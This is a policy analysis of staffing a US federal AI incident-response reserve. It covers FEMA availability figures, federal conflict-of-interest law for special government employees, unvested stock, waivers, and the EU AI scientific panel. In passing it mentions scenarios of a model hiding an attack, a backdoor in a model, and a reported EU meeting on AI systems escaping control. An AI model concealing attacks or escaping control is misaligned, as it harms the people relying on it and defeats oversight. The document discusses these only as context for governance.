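FEMA's record suggests that 8 per cent is not unrealistically low. When Hurricane Maria struck in 2017, 18 of its 23 specialist groups had a quarter or less of their staff available. Across the whole disaster workforce, the share available was 4 per cent in November 2024, and GAO put it at 12 per cent at the start of the 2025 hurricane season. It has since recovered to a little over 30 per cent, a FEMA official told CBS News in 2026. That roughly matches the agency's count in June 2026 of over 5,700 available out of nearly 20,000 (FEMA, 2026).

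FEMA's shares fell so low largely because people were already working on other disasters, which would rarely be true of an AI reserve. But AI incidents can come close together, as they did in the summer of 2026. If the reserve sent 20 of its 34 people to the first incident, it would have 14 left for the next, perhaps none with the right skill.

### Who would be there to meet them

Even 34 reservists would be a lot for some agencies to absorb. If one permanent specialist could supervise five newcomers, 34 reservists would need seven supervisors, about a third of the staff CAISI had when O'Brien and colleagues wrote, and CAISI would still have its own work to do.

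Staff would also have to arrange passes, computers and accounts for the reservists. Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that federal hiring teams are often short-staffed even in normal times. Many recruiters know little about AI, and they cannot rely on advanced degrees to identify good candidates because some highly skilled researchers lack them. A central office could learn to do this work well, but it might become a bottleneck when several agencies needed reservists at once.

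These weaknesses have probably grown. The federal government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). Most did not work on AI, but a reserve also depends on personnel officers, security staff and computer support. Over 4,300 people left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55 per cent more than the year before. GAO found that FEMA had cut staff without checking whether it would still have enough for its mission.

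One precedent for an AI reserve has also shrunk. O'Brien and colleagues suggest modelling the corps's legal powers on the Homeland Security Department's Surge Capacity Force, in which federal employees from other offices volunteer to help FEMA. In 2017 the force deployed 2,740 people from within the department, and another 1,323 joined from elsewhere in government. ASIS International reported that FEMA had 600 people available in 2025 and 240 for the 2026 hurricane season. The decline is approximate because the 2017 figures count people who deployed or joined, while the later figures count people who were available. Federal job cuts would not take members from an AI reserve that recruits from companies and universities, but they could remove the permanent federal staff who know which system has failed and who is allowed to switch it off.

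## Conflicts of interest with AI companies

Excluding people with conflicts of interest could sharply shrink an AI reserve, but ignoring the conflicts would be risky because an engineer from an AI company could do harm in several ways while serving on a government team.

An engineer from an AI company could favour their employer, perhaps by blaming a customer's settings for a fault in the company's model. They might do this unintentionally, since people tend to trust systems they helped to build. They could also hurt a rival, for example by recommending that its model stay switched off for longer than necessary, or take the rival's secrets back to their employer. They could steer the official account of an incident in a way that later affects regulation. Even if nobody misbehaves, the public may distrust the findings, as the Army found with Detachment 201. A report that cleared a company's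 model would convince few people if the company's own staff had helped to write it.

Several sections of title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, each cover some of the conflicts of interest that corps members may have with AI companies, but no single US rule covers them all.

### Sixty days and 130 days

The rules depend partly on how long someone serves. Section 202 defines special government employees as people who serve for up to 130 days in any 365, "with or without compensation", so a reservist who waives pay is still a government employee with nearly all the same obligations. Waiving pay lifts only the section 209 ban on taking outside pay for government work, and special government employees are already exempt from that ban.

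A lower threshold, 60 days, affects two other sets of rules. The first covers representing others in dealings with the government. Section 203 forbids employees to take pay for it, and section 205 forbids it even when unpaid. Both sections restrict special government employees less. The second set, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2021), covers financial disclosure. In the table, a "case" is a matter with named parties, such as a contract, an investigation or a lawsuit.

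| Days of service | Representing the employer before the government | Financial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 | Forbidden only in cases the reservist worked on | Usually a confidential report (Form 450) |
| 61 to 130 | Also forbidden in any case pending at the agency where the reservist serves | A public report (Form 278e) for senior or highly paid posts, otherwise confidential |
| More than 130 expected | Forbidden in almost any federal matter, as for regular employees | Depends on the post |

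Reservists can reach 60 days more easily than it seems, because part of a day counts as a full day. A reservist who worked through an eight-week investigation without a day off would serve 56 days, and two three-day exercises in the same year would bring the total to 62. If the reservist had served at CAISI, they could then no longer represent their company in any case pending at the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, even cases unrelated to the incident.

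### Matters that affect a reservist's finances

Section 208 would cause a reserve the most trouble. The statute makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know would directly and predictably affect their own finances. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or five years for a wilful offence. Investigating and giving advice both count as taking part, so the mostly advisory role in OPM's scout.gov draft would not exempt anyone.

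The law also treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own, according to the Office of Government Ethics guide *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024). This applies to non-profit employers too, so a METR researcher could not work on a decision that would affect METR's income. It also applies to prospective employers, so a university researcher negotiating a job with an AI company takes on that company's interests for the purposes of section 208. A spouse's shares count as well, but a spouse's salary matters only if the decision would affect the spouse's own job or pay.

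Fedweek, a news service for federal employees, reported a reminder from the ethics office that shareholders must stay out of matters affecting their company even when an effect on the share price is unlikely. This would apply to a researcher who owns shares in a very large employer, even if one incident would hardly move the price.

The regulations do let employees disregard small holdings of listed shares, up to $15,000 when the company is a party to the matter. But the exemption covers only shares that trade on an American exchange, and it does not remove the conflict that comes from working for the company.

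Under a separate regulation on the appearance of bias, an employee needs the agency's permission to take part in a case if their outside employer is a party and a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their impartiality. The rule generally continues to apply for a year after the employee leaves that employer. It partly addresses public distrust, but the agency decides what a reasonable person would think.

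### Why unvested shares are so difficult

AI companies pay many of their researchers partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares in stages if the employee stays. The employee does not own a share until its unit "vests", but the Office of Government Ethics counts the unit as a financial interest from the day the company grants it. RSUs don't qualify for the small-holding exemption, whatever their value, because they are not yet shares.

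People usually resolve a conflict by selling the asset. Someone with restricted stock units (RSUs) could do this only if the company handed over the shares early. If those shares are worth more than $10,000, the ethics office may treat them as a special payment for joining the government, and the employee would then have to stay out of the company's cases for two years. A company can avoid this if it already had a policy of giving shares early to people who leave for other reasons. Regular government employees who sell can also defer the capital gains tax, but the tax code excludes special government employees.

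Giving up the units would end the conflict they create, but it could cost a researcher far more than the government would pay for the work. A researcher might forfeit $2 million in unvested units to do ten days of work for about $7,500, based on the 2025 limit on ordinary federal salaries. A researcher who goes back to the company afterwards also remains its employee, so its interests still count as their own. Reservists who keep their jobs therefore cannot fully resolve the conflict by selling or surrendering shares, which leaves recusal or a waiver.

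The Justice Department's March 2026 opinion let Tech Force managers keep their deferred pay, but it is of limited help to an AI reserve because it concerns section 209, from which special government employees are already exempt. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026), the department reasoned that deferred pay granted before government service rewards past work, so it can keep vesting during unpaid leave. The department warned that new grants during service could be treated differently, advised companies to settle any discretionary awards before nominating staff, and did not address start-ups. On section 208, it simply assumed that members would stay out of anything affecting their companies.

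The Office of Personnel Management's *Pounding the Rock at OPM* argues that it is common sense not to treat earlier pay as a reward for government service. This is persuasive as a reading of section 209, but it does not address the objection raised by Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, to people advising on AI while holding AI shares. Painter told Nextgov/FCW (*DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists*, 2026) that the Bush administration would have refused such an arrangement, and that an ethics lawyer should not have to "babysit" the person.

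### When an agency can waive the rule

An agency can issue a waiver under section 208 before the work begins. The employee must disclose the interest in full, and the appointing official must find that it is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the employee's work. According to *Resolving Conflicts of Interest*, an archived guide from the ethics office, agencies generally consider a waiver only if neither recusal nor selling the asset is reasonable. A reservist with rare skills would often meet that condition.

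The finding itself is harder to make, because $2 million in the company under investigation is hard to call insubstantial. Officials may consider how badly they need the person, but need alone is not enough. A more generous waiver lets the need for someone's services outweigh the conflict, but it applies only to special government employees on formal federal advisory committees. A team that examines a failing model is probably not such a committee. Congress could extend this waiver to an AI reserve, perhaps requiring a second official to approve each use.

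Agencies must give a copy of a waiver to anyone who asks, although they can withhold confidential details. They do not have to announce waivers, so outsiders have to know what to ask for.

### After the reservist goes home

Section 207 permanently bars former employees from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf in any case they worked on personally and substantially. A reservist who had investigated a company's model could go back to that company and help repair the model, but could not argue the company's case to officials. The ban exempts purely scientific or technical information supplied under procedures the agency accepts. Highly paid reservists who serve 60 days or more in their final year also face a one-year limit on lobbying their old agency.

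Some employers read the rule more strictly than its text requires. O'Brien and colleagues cite the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose lawyers tell staff that if they work on a matter as special government employees, they cannot work on it when they return. This advice may be too cautious, but a researcher whose career depends on one line of research would have good reason not to join the roster.

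The rule is weakest on regulation because sections 203, 205 and 207 restrict reservists mainly in cases with named parties, and a regulation that applies to all AI developers has no named parties. A reservist could spend a month on an incident, return to the company and then lobby against the regulation that the incident prompted. Federal ethics rules forbid reservists from using non-public information for private gain, but not from using their reputation as experts who worked on the incident.

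Under the Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905), a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and must be removed from their job. Other statutes let companies sue over stolen trade secrets and let prosecutors seek up to ten years in prison for deliberate theft. These laws work best against someone who copies a file, and are nearly useless against a researcher who learns that a rival company tried and abandoned a training method, then quietly drops the same idea at their own company.

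O'Brien and colleagues suggest "ethical walls", which keep reservists away from information that could create a conflict. One version would let an outsider send test questions to a rival's model without seeing its weights or training records. The outsider could find many faults this way, but probably not where a backdoor came from.

### Four calls to the same researcher

A hypothetical researcher tests models at company A and holds $2 million in unvested units. The government has already appointed the researcher as a special government employee and granted a clearance. Ethics lawyers would decide each case on its facts, so the answers below are only the likely ones.

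**If Company A's own model fails**, the researcher almost certainly cannot serve as a reservist, because the outcome would affect their units and their employer. A waiver would be very hard to justify. The researcher can still help as an employee of A by finding logs, explaining how the model works and running tests that the government team asks for. Section 208 does not apply to a company's staff when they speak for the company.

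**The failing model belongs to company B, a rival of the researcher's employer, A.** This is the most uncertain case. A is not a party, so the researcher has a conflict only if the outcome would directly and predictably affect A's finances. If the task is to find a minor fault, any benefit to A is speculative and the researcher can probably take part. If the team has to advise on whether to shut B's model down, and A is the obvious replacement, the benefit is easy to predict. The federal regulations contain a similar example, in which someone reviewing a new drug owns shares in the maker of the only competing one. Because so few companies make frontier models, cautious lawyers would probably want a waiver. Officials could defend one, especially if it limited the researcher to diagnosis and left the shutdown decision to others. B would also have to agree to give a rival's employee access to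 its model, unless the agency had the power to require it.

**A grid operator is using A's model.** The researcher has a conflict of interest even though the operator is the one in trouble, because A could lose contracts and face lawsuits if its model is found to have hidden an attack. The researcher therefore cannot help decide whether the model is at fault or whether the operator should keep it. Lawyers might allow work on a separate task that does not affect A's interests, such as securing unrelated equipment, but that would waste the knowledge that led the government to call the researcher.

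**Officials must decide whether to restrict all such models.** The researcher probably still could not take part, even though the decision does not single out A. Section 208 covers decisions about a small, identifiable group as well as named companies, and the makers of frontier models are such a group. It would not cover a very broad policy, such as one on the use of computers across the economy. Members of federal advisory committees have an exemption for general matters that affect their employer in the same way as others in its industry, but the exemption does not cover shares they own. The researcher could still argue A's case in public, as A's employee.

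The answers are strictest where the researcher knows most, and OPM's unfinished rules for the AI reserve could make them stricter still.

### Excluding company staff, as the European Union does

The EU took the simplest approach for the scientific panel that helps enforce the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. Members must declare their interests and those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. American reservists would mostly file confidential reports, so the public would know much less about their interests.

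LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains that the draft of October 2024 required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and that the Commission narrowed this to independence from AI providers. The final text does not expressly ban experts from owning shares in AI companies or having worked for them. The Commission considers possible conflicts again whenever it assigns a member to a task, which is a form of recusal within an already independent group.

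The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, most of them academics, which shows that a government can find good people outside the AI companies. The members include Hjalmar Wijk of METR, one of the three outsiders who investigated OpenAI's agents, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Former employees have some of the companies' knowledge and no longer draw a salary from them, but what they know about the newest models goes out of date and they may still own shares.

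The panel can also obtain facts from companies without having their staff as members. If a third of the members agree, the member leading a task can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for the most capable models, can refuse the request. The office shares what it receives only with the members working on that task, who must first state how they will protect it. Members can also hold public hearings with companies. This is a sensible way to get evidence from companies without making them advisers, and an American reserve could copy it if its agency had similar legal powers.

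However, the panel is unproven as a model for emergencies. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). On 9 October it called a special meeting about AI systems escaping control, more than two months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents. That may be quick enough for advice on enforcement, the panel's job, but it would be far too late for a failing power grid. Strict independence also matters more for a body whose advice can lead to penalties than for a team trying to restore a service.

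### What the other remedies would cost

In a hypothetical incident, ten reservists have the required skill. Four work at company A, three at company B, and three at universities or non-profits with no financial tie to either company. The table shows how many of the ten could advise the government in each of the four situations above, and therefore how much expertise the government would lose under each remedy.

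| Remedy | A's model fails | B's model fails | Grid operator uses A's model | Limits on all such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude company staff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recusal, if lawyers treat rivals as affected | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recusal, with waivers for the rival's staff | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Company staff supply facts and others advise | 3, with 4 supplying facts | 3, with 3 supplying facts | 3, with 4 supplying facts | 3, with 7 supplying facts |

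Because the AI industry has so few companies, requiring company staff to recuse themselves can produce the same response team as excluding them. Unlike a permanent ban, recusal keeps them on the roster for incidents that affect no AI developer's finances, so they could, for example, help a hospital recover from an attack by criminals who trained their own model. Recusal also works only if someone enforces it. Painter doubted that anyone could judge how easy recusal would be for Tech Force members without knowing what work they would do, and the same is true of a reserve whose tasks nobody has defined.

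Waivers for a rival's staff double the size of the team when A's model fails, and more than double it when B's does. They also reduce public trust somewhat, since people would reasonably ask why the government let B's engineers judge A's model. Publishing each waiver as soon as security allows would help maintain that trust. The notice could include the person's employer, a range for the value of their shares and the decisions they had to leave to others. Some researchers would refuse to serve if strangers could learn what they own, but a broad range such as "over $1 million" reveals little beyond what people would already guess about a senior employee.

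Teams that mix staff from several companies with independent experts are useful because members can challenge one another's conclusions. An engineer from company B is likely to notice if an engineer from a third company is too lenient toward company A. But section 208 applies to each person separately, so everyone with a conflict would still need a waiver. A mixed team also doesn't protect against bias when the companies share an interest. If the question is whether to restrict all frontier models, engineers from three companies may sincerely agree on an answer that suits all three.

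Letting company staff supply facts while others advise preserves the most expertise, provided that the advisers know what to ask. But the company may then decide which facts they see. Lying to federal investigators is a crime, but a selective answer may be truthful. The independent members would therefore need to put their requests in writing, choose some of the logs themselves and repeat the most important tests on their own copy of the model. Three people might struggle to do all of that in the first few days, which is a reason to recruit more specialists from outside the companies.

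A reserve would probably work best with a mix of company staff and independent experts. Staff of the affected company would supply facts, a rival's staff would help with the diagnosis under published waivers, and independent experts would lead the team and write its advice. In the example, all ten people would have a role in every situation. Only the three independent experts would advise on general restrictions, where company staff have the strongest shared interest and there is usually more time to find other advisers.

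Much of the legal work could happen before an incident. The reserve office could collect disclosures when members enrol and ask ethics lawyers to consider each combination of member's employer and model developer. Five frontier companies would produce 25 combinations. In five of them, a company's staff would be examining its own model, and the lawyers could rule those out immediately. For the other 20, they could draft waivers that say which tasks a rival's employee may do. During an incident, an official would still have to check the facts and sign the waiver.
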